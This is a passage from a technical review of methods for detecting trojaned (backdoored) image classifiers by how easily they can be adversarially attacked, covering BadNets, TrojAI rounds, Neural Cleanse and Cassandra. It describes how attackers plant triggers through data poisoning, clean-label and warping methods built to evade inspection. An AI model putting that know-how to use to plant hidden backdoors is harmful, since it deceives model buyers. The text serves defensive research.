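# Detecting trojaned models by how easily they can be attacked: methods, assumptions and alternatives

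## What is a trojaned model, and what does an inspector have to go on?

A trojaned, or backdoored, model is a machine-learning model that somebody has altered so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input carries a secret signal, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is called the trojan. Most research on trojans concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A trojan in an image classifier makes it put pictures with the trigger in the wrong class.

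The threat comes from how people obtain models. Training a large network is expensive, so many organisations pay someone else to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. Either way, they receive a file of numerical weights and know little about how they were produced. They can measure the model's accuracy on test images, but a well-made trojaned model also scores well, so researchers have looked for other signs. Some detectors rely on the idea that a trojan makes a model unusually easy to fool, even for someone who does not know the trigger. Others examine what happens inside the network.

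The standard example of a trojan comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a network to classify American traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. For the trojaned version, they copied training images of stop signs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. The trojaned network scored 89.3% on clean signs, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer has no clean version of the model to compare it with. The trojaned network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

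In mathematical terms, the attacker adds a second term to the training objective. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, write the quantity that training minimises in essentially this form:

loss = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x′), t)

Here f is the model and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label. The first sum runs over clean images x with their true classes y. The second runs over triggered images x′, all labeled t, the attacker's target class. A triggered image's true class is called its source class. In the traffic example, the source is "stop" and the target is "speed limit". An accuracy test on clean images covers only the first sum, so it cannot expose the trojan.

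An attacker can produce the second term without changing the formula, by adding mislabelled images to the training data. This is called data poisoning, and it is the most common method in the literature according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a trojan in a face-recognition model with only 57 photographs of people who appeared to be wearing the same purple sunglasses. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was above 90%.

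### Kinds of trigger

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) defines a trigger broadly, as any characteristic of the input that the model can recognise and the attacker can use. A detector that searches for one kind of trigger may therefore miss another.

| Kind | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Overwrites a small region with a fixed pattern | A yellow square on a traffic sign |
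| Blended pattern | Mixes a faint second image into the whole picture | A cartoon that shows through like a watermark |
| Image filter | Changes the colours of the whole picture | A sepia tone or an Instagram filter |
| Warping | Shifts existing pixels slightly and adds nothing | A smooth distortion that is hard to notice |
| Sample-specific | Gives every input its own trigger | A near-invisible pattern that varies with the image |
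| Clean-label | Puts the trigger only on training images of the target class, with correct labels | Faint stripes across images of that class |

Chen and colleagues made a blended trigger by computing α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is a key image, x is a normal photograph and α sets how strongly the key shows. The attacker can use a smaller α in the training data than in the attack, which makes the key fainter in the poisoned photographs. With random noise as the key and 115 poisoned photographs, an α of 0.2 in training and 0.5 in the attack gave a success rate of 97%.

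Warping is even harder to see. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) drew random displacements on a 4-by-4 grid, interpolated them into a smooth field over the whole image, and resampled the pixels along it. People who tried to tell warped images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time, against at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. Nguyen and Tran's first models learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and an existing detector caught them easily. They fixed this by adding training images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp set off the trojan.

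Patches and blends normally look the same on every image. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) calls these universal triggers, and calls those that vary from image to image sample-specific. Most early attacks used universal triggers, and *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) presented sample-specific triggers as a more powerful alternative. Unlike the other entries in the table, the clean-label entry describes how the attacker plants the trojan rather than what the trigger looks like. This method appeals to attackers because someone who checks the training labels by hand finds nothing wrong.

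The attacker also decides which classes the trigger affects. In an all-to-one trojan, the trigger makes the model assign images of any class to a single target class. A source-specific trojan works only on one or a few chosen classes, so the yellow square might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on a warning sign. Reese and colleagues report that the makers of the TrojAI benchmark built such trojans by also putting the trigger on images from other classes and leaving their labels correct, so that the model had to learn the combination of trigger and class. In an all-to-all trojan, every class has its own target, usually the next class on the list. Gu and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, using a bright mark in the corner as the trigger. The model classified a marked 3 as a 4 and a marked 4 as a 5, and the attack worked on more than 99%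 of marked images.

### What the inspector has

Nguyen and Tran sort defences by when they act. Some clean the training data, which doesn't help a buyer who never sees that data. Some examine the finished model before anyone uses it, and others check each input while the model is running. STRIP, a method of the last kind, superimposes other images on the input and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant, as it would if a trigger were overriding everything else.

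Detectors that measure how easily a model can be fooled are used to judge the model in advance, so the defender has to work out whether a trigger exists without having seen one. This differs from screening inputs, where the defender will receive an input containing the trigger if the attacker ever uses it.

How hard it is to detect a trojan depends on what the inspector has. Sikka and colleagues assume full access to the architecture and weights (white-box access) and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, which need not come from the training data. Their inspector has no triggered images and does not know the trigger, the source classes, the target class or how the model was trained. They also assume that the trojan still works if the trigger changes slightly, because an attacker could not otherwise rely on it in the real world. Other inspectors have only black-box access, meaning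 they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of an online service does.

Some detectors also need a collection of other models already known to be clean or trojaned. With enough of these, an inspector can compute measurements on each model and train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups. Benchmarks supply thousands of such models, but a company that has just bought one model will rarely have a collection like this. A detector that works without reference models is therefore more useful to the company than one that needs them and gets the same score.

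### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, found by optimisation, that makes the model misclassify x + δ. Models that nobody has tampered with also have this weakness. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in those models, whereas a trojan is put there on purpose.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Different norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For example, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, turning a 20-by-20 patch from black to white gives an L1 norm of 1,200, an L2 norm of about 35 and an L∞ norm of 1. Changing every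 value by 8/255, which is hard to see, gives norms of about 4,700, 12 and 0.03, so the patch is the smaller change under L1 but the larger one under L2 and L∞. The change made by an image filter may be large under all three norms even though the result looks like an ordinary photograph.

Most adversarial perturbations work on one image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single δ that causes misclassification on most of the images it is added to, and a targeted UAP sends them all to the same class. This is very close to what an all-to-one patch trigger does, except that an attacker trains the trigger into the model, while a UAP is found by searching a finished model. An inspector who finds a small pattern that flips most images to one class cannot tell from that alone which it is. Reese and colleagues write that false alarms were a major problem throughout the TrojAI programme,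 and that this was part of the reason its test team tried to build accurate models that resist adversarial attack.

### The TrojAI benchmark

TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026. In each round of the programme, the test team released some models labelled as clean or trojaned, so that researchers could develop detectors, and kept others hidden. Researchers submitted their detectors as software packages, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on the hidden models. By the end, the team had trained 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, ranging from small image classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

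The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams spent time adjusting their probabilities in response, and the programme later switched to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in three of the four possible trojaned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

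AUC doesn't determine the threshold for rejecting a model. It also doesn't reflect how common trojans are. Half the models in a TrojAI round are trojaned, and if the share among models on the market is much lower, the same detector will raise many more false alarms for every trojan it catches.

Much of the published work on image classifiers uses the first three rounds, all from 2020. The models in these rounds are more than 99% accurate at classifying invented traffic signs that the team pasted onto photographs of roads.

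| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released | 1,000 | 1,104 | 1,008 |
| Hidden test models | 100 | 144 | 288 |
| Classes per model | 5 | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 |
| Architectures | 3 | 22 or 23 | As Round 2 |
| Triggers | Single-colour polygons | Polygons or Instagram filters | As Round 2 |
| Source classes | All | 1, 2 or all | As Round 2 |
| Clean images per class | 100 | 10 or 20 | 10 to 20 |
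| Adversarial training | No | No | Yes |

In Round 1, according to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the polygons covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, and the team poisoned roughly 10% or 50% of the images in the target class. A software bug left four of the released models and two of the hidden ones labelled as trojaned with no trigger in them, so results that include those models rely on a few wrong labels. Round 2 varied the poisoning more widely, from 1% to 50%. The number of architectures is uncertain because NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists 23 in one place and 22 in another. Sikka and colleagues give 23, and *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) gives 22.

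Round 3 kept the design of Round 2 and added adversarial training, in which the model trains partly on adversarially perturbed images so that it learns to resist them. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the team used two methods: projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up a perturbation over 2 to 16 small steps, and a single-step method that needs less computation. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, and the team applied them to 10% or 30% of the training batches.

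The number of classes, the architectures, the kinds of trigger and the source classes all changed between Rounds 1 and 2, so any of these changes could explain why a detector does worse on Round 2. Comparing Rounds 2 and 3 is a better test of whether a detector depends on how easily a model can be fooled, because the only planned change between them was adversarial training.

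## Why would a trojan make a model easier to attack?

Detectors that measure how easy a model is to fool depend on the shortcut hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a trojan creates a shortcut from many inputs to the target class, and an optimiser searching for an easy way to fool the model should find it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set out this idea and proposed one of the earliest trojan detectors. There is a fairly strong case that the shortcut exists when the trigger is small, but it is much less certain that an attack will use it.

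### How training creates a shortcut

A model with an all-to-one trojan has learned to put triggered images from every class in the target class, t. Adding the trigger to almost any clean image therefore produces a nearby image that the model assigns to t. A decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer changes, lies between the two images. If the trigger is small, that boundary is close to the clean image.

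Wang and colleagues put this as an inequality. Write δ(i→t) for the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model assign all images of class i to t, and |T| for the size of the trigger. The trigger is itself a perturbation that does this, so the smallest one cannot be larger:

δ(i→t) ≤ |T|

The inequality holds for any model in which the trigger works on every image of class i, whatever the network does internally. If the trigger works on 95% of the images, the inequality holds for those 95%. With a source-specific trojan, it holds only for images from the source classes.

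A detector also has to tell the target class from the others, and the inequality alone is not enough for that. Wang and colleagues add that |T| should be much smaller than the smallest perturbation that sends all images to any other class, because attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. This is an assumption about typical models, and it fails if the trigger is large or if some untouched class happens to be easy to reach.

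The smallest perturbation that sends inputs to the target class can even be smaller than the trigger, because the model may respond to only part of the trigger. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) searched for a universal perturbation towards each class of a ten-class model with a patch trojan. The perturbation towards the target class had an L1 norm of 4.49, against an average of 53.76 for the other nine classes.

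Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, a detector that judges models by their universal perturbations, describe the same idea in terms of energy. They define the energy E of a perturbation as its L1 norm. Let E(A→B) be the energy needed to carry images of class A across the boundary into class B in a clean model, and E′(A→B) the energy needed in a trojaned one. At the same success rate, they expect that

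E′(A→B) < E(A→B) and E′(B→A) < E(B→A)

The attack difficulty, γ = E/S, is a perturbation's energy E divided by its success rate S, which allows comparison between perturbations with different success rates. A perturbation with an energy of 800 that fools 80% of images has a difficulty of 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues call this a theoretical justification, but they state it as a hypothesis and support it with a drawing of a distorted boundary. The hypothesis is also broader than Wang and colleagues' inequality, which covers only perturbations towards the target class. If B is the target, the trojan's training objective gives a reason why moving inputs from A to B would become easier, but no obvious reason why moving them from B to A would.

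### A linear example

The way an inspector measures the perturbation matters a great deal, as a model simple enough to solve by hand can show. Suppose a linear model computes a margin between two classes, the score of the correct class minus the score of the target class. It answers correctly as long as the margin is above zero. On a clean image, the margin is 2. The margin depends on 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1, so changing one pixel by 1 in the right direction lowers the margin by 0.1.

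The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any pixel, so the most effective attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε. This lowers the margin by 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε, and the label flips at ε = 0.2. The L1 norm measures the total change, so the most effective attack changes the pixels with the largest weights. Here every weight is 0.1, so flipping the label takes a total change of 2/0.1 = 20.

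An attacker could now plant one of two trojans in the model. Each uses extra pixels that are 0 in clean images, so the margins on those images stay the same and an accuracy test wouldn't detect the trojan.

- Trojan A adds 4 pixels of weight 1.
- Trojan B adds 100 pixels of weight 0.04.

Turning all the trigger pixels fully on lowers the margin by 4 in both cases, from 2 to −2, so the two triggers work equally well. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the smallest changes that flip the label are:

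| Norm | Clean model | Trojan A | Trojan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| L2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| L1 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

Both trojans reduce the smallest L∞ perturbation needed for an attack to 2/(10 + 4), or about 0.143, because its size depends on the sum of all the weights and each trojan adds 4 to that sum. The smallest L1 perturbation needed depends only on the largest weight. Trojan A raises the largest weight from 0.1 to 1, which reduces the required L1 perturbation from 20 to 2. Trojan B leaves the largest weight at 0.1, so the required L1 perturbation stays at 20.

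An inspector who measures L1 would easily detect trojan A but could not detect trojan B. One who measures L∞ would get a weaker signal from both, a fall of 29%, and a clean model with a margin of 1.43 would give the same reading. Choosing a norm therefore means making an assumption about the trigger. The inequality also holds for trojan B, but it doesn't help there because the trigger has an L1 size of 100, while an L1 perturbation of 20 is enough to fool even the clean model.

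The example also shows that an attack on a trojaned model can succeed with little or no use of the trojan. In the L∞ attack, trigger pixels account for 4/14 (29%) of the fall in the margin, and ordinary pixels account for the rest. The smallest L1 attack uses only trigger pixels on trojan A but none on trojan B.

To move an image out of the target class using the trigger pixels, an attack would have to make them darker than blank. This is impossible once the limits on pixel values apply, so the attack is as hard as it is on the clean model. At least in this simple case, Zhang and colleagues are wrong to expect that a trojan makes it easier to move images both into and out of the target class.

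*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result for linear classifiers. The proof assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern added to the image, and that the classifier separates clean images by a wide margin. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of an adversarial perturbation's length that lies along the trigger's direction. However large the trigger or the margin, this minimum never rises above about 0.38, which allows an angle of 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. The paper concludes that the two are very similar, but the theorem shows only that the perturbation points partly in the trigger's direction, and only for linear classifiers.

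### Does an attack take the shortcut?

Networks used in practice have many layers, and an optimiser can fool them in many ways. Sikka and colleagues accept that trojaned models contain shortcuts but doubt that adversarial attacks reliably find them. An attack on a single image may find a change that works only on that image, and a universal attack may find a pattern unrelated to the trigger. In either case, how easily the attack succeeds reflects the model's ordinary weaknesses.

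Sikka and colleagues see evidence for this in their own test of Cassandra, which reached an AUC of 0.88 on Round 1 of TrojAI but only 0.59 on Round 2. They attribute the drop to universal attacks that failed to find the shortcut. They may be right, but they did not check whether the attacks had missed it, and the two rounds differ in several other ways.

A model recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, so a perturbation that resembles wings can push other images into the aeroplane class, whether or not a trojan targets that class. Xu and colleagues believe this explains some of the errors earlier detectors made in their tests. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes more generally that every class's detection score reflects the class's own features, and that a target class's score also reflects the trigger. It proposes suppressing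 the class's own features during the search so that only the trigger's contribution remains.

There is also evidence that attacks end up at planted shortcuts. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) used trojans as a defence, planting "trapdoors" in their own models and expecting attackers to find these before any natural weaknesses. Perturbations from standard attacks, including PGD, produced neuron activations similar to those of the trapdoors, and the defence detected such attacks with high accuracy. However, Shan and colleagues wanted attackers to find the trapdoors, unlike someone who plants a trojan and wants it to stay hidden. They also report that attacks designed to avoid the trapdoors weakened the defence, so the models still had other weaknesses to exploit.

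Mu and colleagues tested models that attackers might actually produce. They ran untargeted attacks, which count any wrong answer as a success, on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Clean models spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the other nine classes, with about 11% in each. Trojaned models classified more than 40% of the attacked images as the target class, whether the trigger was a patch, a blend or a warp.

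Mu and colleagues also found that the attacked images resembled triggered images inside the network. They suspect that a trojan creates "backdoor neurons" which an attack is likely to activate. The follow-up paper, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), still offers this as speculation. A simpler explanation for part of the resemblance is that two images the model puts in the same class tend to have similar representations in its later layers, even if one was attacked and the other contains a trigger.

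### Comparing the neurons

In *Attack To Defend*, which proposes a detector based on adversarial sensitivity, Fares and Nandakumar (2024) tried to answer this question by comparing the neurons changed by a trojan's trigger with those changed by an attack. They recorded the activations (the neurons' values) of a model with a patch trojan on a clean image and on the same image with the trigger. The 10,000 neurons that changed most were their estimate of the trojan's pathway. They then attacked the clean image and listed the 10,000 neurons that the attack changed most.

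Fares and Nandakumar compared the lists by dividing the number of neurons on both by the number on at least one, a measure called intersection over union. If the lists share 5,000 neurons and contain 15,000 different neurons in total, the result is one third. They repeated the procedure on clean models, using both CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The overlap tended to be higher in the trojaned models. They concluded that the trojan creates an easy pathway and that adversarial attacks exploit it.

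This is a real answer to Sikka and colleagues, because it compares what the trigger and the attack do inside the model. If attacks on trojaned models worked only through mechanisms unrelated to the trojan, there would be little reason for the overlap to rise. But the comparison with clean models is not strict, because in a clean model the attack changes the prediction while the trigger is just a small patch that doesn't. In a trojaned model, both change the prediction, often to the same class. That alone would produce some extra overlap, even if the attack reached the target class through a mechanism unrelated to the trojan.

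The experiment also does not establish that the shared neurons make the attack easier, because Fares and Nandakumar did not disable them to see whether it became harder. They report that the gap between trojaned and clean models appeared across architectures and kinds of trojan but varied in size with both, so an inspector cannot assume a large gap in a model of unknown origin. They point out that earlier work did not prove that trojaned models are more sensitive to attack, and they do not prove it either.

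Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) addressed part of the problem in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, processes each as a "token", and collects the information for its final answer in one extra token. Using known triggers, they averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean images at each layer to get a direction for the trojan. Subtracting that direction from the weights removed the trojan in almost every model, so the direction did control the trojan's behaviour.

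They then attacked clean images with PGD, limiting each pixel change to 8/255, and measured the cosine similarity between the attack's effect on the extra token and the trojan's direction. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. They separated the attacks that ended in the target class from those that ended in other classes. These are the averages for models trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

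| Trigger | Layer | Attacks ending in the target class | Attacks ending elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping (WaNet) | 6 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| Coarser colours (BPP) | 6 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 11 | 0.29 | −0.02 |

For the two triggers that are hard to see, successful attacks toward the target class closely followed the trojan's direction by the middle of the network. For the visible patch, the similarity rose only near the end, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that rise to the shared prediction. They explain the difference by the limit on the perturbation, since an attack that can change each pixel by only 8/255 can imitate a nearly invisible trigger but not a bright patch. Under the same limit, an attack on trojan A in the linear example could lower the margin by only 0.13 through the trigger pixels, but it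 needs to lower it by 2.

Attacked images were also classified as the target class less often than in Mu and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, the share was between 16% and 38% at the same poisoning rate, depending on the trigger. On CIFAR-100, where an even spread would put about 1% in each class, it was 41% for BPP, 4% for WaNet and 0.2% for a blended trigger. It was about 8% for the patch, but some other classes in that model had similar shares. Counting how many attacked images end up in each class would therefore detect some trojans and miss others, especially in models with many classes.

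The results for patches seem to conflict with those of Fares and Nandakumar, who found their overlap in models with patch trojans. The difference may come from the architecture, since Fares and Nandakumar used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. It may also be that Karayalçin and colleagues measured only the extra token, and their own results show that information about a visible patch reaches that token late. If an attack used the patch's pathway in other tokens earlier, Karayalçin and colleagues would not have detected it.

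## How do detectors search for an unusually cheap attack?

An inspector who has a model's weights can compute its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output. Gradient-based detectors run an optimiser that follows these gradients to build a perturbation step by step, and then examine the resulting perturbation.

Clean models also have patterns that fool them on most images, so finding one doesn't show that a model is trojaned. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) showed that, for some ordinary image classifiers, a single, barely visible pattern changed the answer on more than nine photographs in ten. A detector therefore has to show that the attack was unusually easy, by comparing one class with the other classes of the same model, one model with other models, or one attack with another.

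### Searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse compares classes. For each class t, it assumes that t is the target and searches for a trigger with two parts. The pattern Δ is a picture the same size as the input, and the mask m sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, from 0 to 1. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Over a set of clean images, the search minimises

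ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

ℓ is again the cross-entropy, and |m| is the L1 norm of the mask (the sum of its values). The first term pushes the images into class t, and the second keeps the trigger small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. Otherwise, a class could get a low norm only because its trigger worked on fewer images.

The mask norm roughly counts the pixels that the trigger replaces, regardless of how much each pixel changes. A solid 4-by-4 square therefore has a norm of 16 whatever its colour. This measure suits small patches, but a trigger that changes the whole picture slightly has a very large norm.

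Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned models and a clean version of each. They trojaned four of the models themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models that other researchers had trojaned, using triggers that were designed to excite particular neurons and covered about 7% of the image.

| Trojaned model | Classes | Norm of the attacker's trigger | Norm of the trigger found |
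|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The search always found a pattern smaller than the attacker's trigger, which is consistent with the inequality δ(i→t) ≤ |T|. In the first four models, the pattern was in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In the last two, it was in a different place and less than a fifth of the trigger's size. Wang and colleagues think an attack aimed at particular neurons also affects others, so many different patterns can set off the trojan.

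The difference matters if the inspector wants to repair the model. In the model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the trigger they had found. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An inspector can detect a trojan by finding any trigger that easily causes the target class, but removing the trojan by switching off neurons requires a trigger close to the attacker's.

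### How small is too small?

A norm of 171 means little by itself, because norms depend on the size of the images and on how distinct the classes are. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose norm is far below those of the model's other classes. It measures the spread of the norms by the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get the MAD, one takes the median of the norms, finds each norm's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class with norm n is

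index = |n − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose the search on a ten-class model gives norms of 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5. The sorted distances from it are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 77.5, so the MAD is 10. The class with a norm of 20 has an index of 77.5/(1.4826 × 10), or about 5.2, well above the threshold. The next smallest norm, 80, has an index of about 1.2. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the suspicious class a score of about 2.7, because its low norm would pull the mean down and increase the spread.

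The test is much weaker with few classes, and all the models in Round 1 of TrojAI have only five. Suppose a five-class model gives norms of 40, 60, 90, 100 and 130. The median is 90, the distances from it are 50, 30, 0, 10 and 40, and the MAD is 30. The smallest norm is less than half the median, but its index is only 50/(1.4826 × 30), or about 1.1, so the model passes. If the other four norms stayed the same, the smallest would have to fall to about 1 before the test flagged it.

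In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all six trojaned models had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. However, the test also flagged 23 untouched classes in the trojaned YouTube model and one in the model with the square trigger. Wang and colleagues argue that these classes really are easier to attack than the rest, which a user would want to know. That is reasonable security advice, but it doesn't help an inspector identify the class somebody tampered with. In 2026, Reese and colleagues still treat such natural vulnerabilities as a likely source of false alarms.

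Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but this assumes a normal distribution. Under that assumption, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the lower threshold by chance. If the classes were also independent, about one clean ten-class model in five would have at least one flagged class, and a clean model with 1,283 classes would have about 29. The clean YouTube model had none, so the assumption cannot be right for that model. The threshold of 2 is therefore a rule of thumb without a known error rate.

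The search also has to run once for every class, so it takes longer when there are many classes, although the outlier test benefits from having more of them to compare. On the YouTube model it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for more complicated models. They reduced the time for the YouTube model to 1.3 hours by stopping every search after about ten steps, when the ranking of the classes had mostly settled. They then finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and for 100 random ones, which they needed to estimate the spread.

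### Comparing the model with other models

Cassandra uses untargeted universal perturbations, which avoids a search over classes. It compares the results with those from other models, so it works as easily on a model with five classes as on one with a thousand.

The standard way to build a universal perturbation η, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets it out, is to look for a pattern that satisfies two conditions:

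‖η‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + η) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of η, and the second requires η to change the model's answer on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. The algorithm goes through a set of clean images one at a time. For each image, a method called DeepFool estimates the smallest change that would move it across the nearest decision boundary. The algorithm adds this change to η, then shrinks η if it exceeds the limit ε. It makes several passes through the set until η meets the second condition.

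Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.2, so they aim for a fooling rate of at least 80%. They divide the clean images into ten batches and compute a perturbation for each batch under an L∞ limit and another under an L2 limit. From each perturbation they extract three things:

- the attack difficulty, which is its energy divided by its fooling rate
- the 50-by-50-pixel window with the most energy, which might contain traces of a patch trigger
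- a description of the whole perturbation as 1,280 numbers, produced by an image-recognition network.

A classifier trained on models known to be clean or trojaned turns these features into a probability that the model is trojaned. The final score is the average over the ten batches.

Cassandra correctly classified 92.0% of the 1,000 released models in TrojAI's Round 1, compared with 74.0% for Neural Cleanse. Zhang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly training the classifier on four fifths of the models and testing it on the rest until every model had been tested. The training and test models therefore came from the same team and process, which favours a detector that learns from examples. Neural Cleanse had no example models to learn from and only five norms to compare in each model.

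Zhang and colleagues removed some parts of Cassandra and measured its accuracy again to find out which parts mattered. They used Round 0, a trial set of 200 models built in the same way as those in Round 1.

| Perturbations used | Accuracy without attack difficulty | Accuracy with attack difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One, with an L∞ limit | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Ten, with an L∞ limit | 85.0% | 90.0% |
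| Ten with each limit | 85.0% | 92.5% |

Adding attack difficulty improved accuracy in every row of the table, by 5 to 7.5 percentage points. But the classifier was already right 85% of the time from the appearance of the perturbations alone. Cassandra's accuracy may therefore come mostly from recognising what a trojaned model's perturbations look like, and less from measuring how easily the model can be attacked. The two are hard to separate, because the classifier can partly infer a perturbation's size from its picture, and the table has no row for attack difficulty alone. Adding the second norm helped only when attack difficulty was included, and then by 2.5 points, or five of the 200 models.

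A 2021 revision of Cassandra supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues plotted the energy of each model's universal perturbation against its fooling rate, and the clean and trojaned models in Round 1 overlapped considerably. If trojaned models could always be fooled with much less perturbation energy, the two groups would separate. The revision also dropped the 50-by-50 window and kept the description of the whole perturbation.

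Zhang and colleagues also tested the revised detector on architectures missing from its training set. Its accuracy fell by 6.4% to 14.7%, depending on the dataset. The loss is moderate, but a buyer whose model has an unfamiliar architecture cannot expect the published accuracy. The buyer would also need the collection of labelled models.

Zhang and colleagues report that Cassandra, once its classifier is trained, takes 300 seconds per TrojAI model, against 1,432 for Neural Cleanse. Another version needs no clean images. It starts from random noise and searches for a perturbation that strongly activates every layer of the network, which should disrupt the model's answers on any image. They found that this version takes 216 seconds and is nearly as accurate as the standard one.

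### Comparing two attacks on the same model

An inspector with only the suspect model needs another kind of comparison. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed one that does not depend on perturbation size. Their TrojanNet Detector attacks each image with a universal perturbation and with one made for that image, then checks whether both have the same effect inside the network. They reason that if k is the trojan's target class, both perturbations should use the shortcut to k.

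For each class k, the detector first searches for a universal mask and pattern of the same form as in Neural Cleanse. The pattern must change the model's answer on images from every other class but leave images of class k alone. Let z_j be the model's score for class j on the perturbed image, and y the class it gave the image before the attack. The search minimises

Σ max(z_y − max z_j, −τ) + Σ max(max z_j − z_k, −τ) + λ·|m|

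The first sum runs over images from other classes, and its inner maximum is the highest score of any class except y. Each term is a margin like the one in the linear example, and it falls below zero once the model changes its answer. The second sum runs over images of class k, and its inner maximum is the highest score of any class except k. Each of its terms is below zero as long as the model still assigns the image to class k. The constant τ stops the search from working further on images already well past the boundary.

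The search does not restrict which class the images from other classes move to. A trojan's trigger meets the search's requirements very well when k is the target class, since it moves all other images to that class and leaves the images already there in place. For any other k, the trigger fails the second requirement because it also moves the images of class k.

The detector then attacks each image from the other classes separately, with a mask and pattern that push that image into k. This gives two perturbed versions of every image. The detector records the activations r in the last layer before the classification stage for both versions and computes their cosine similarity:

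v = cos(r(image with the universal pattern), r(image with its own pattern))

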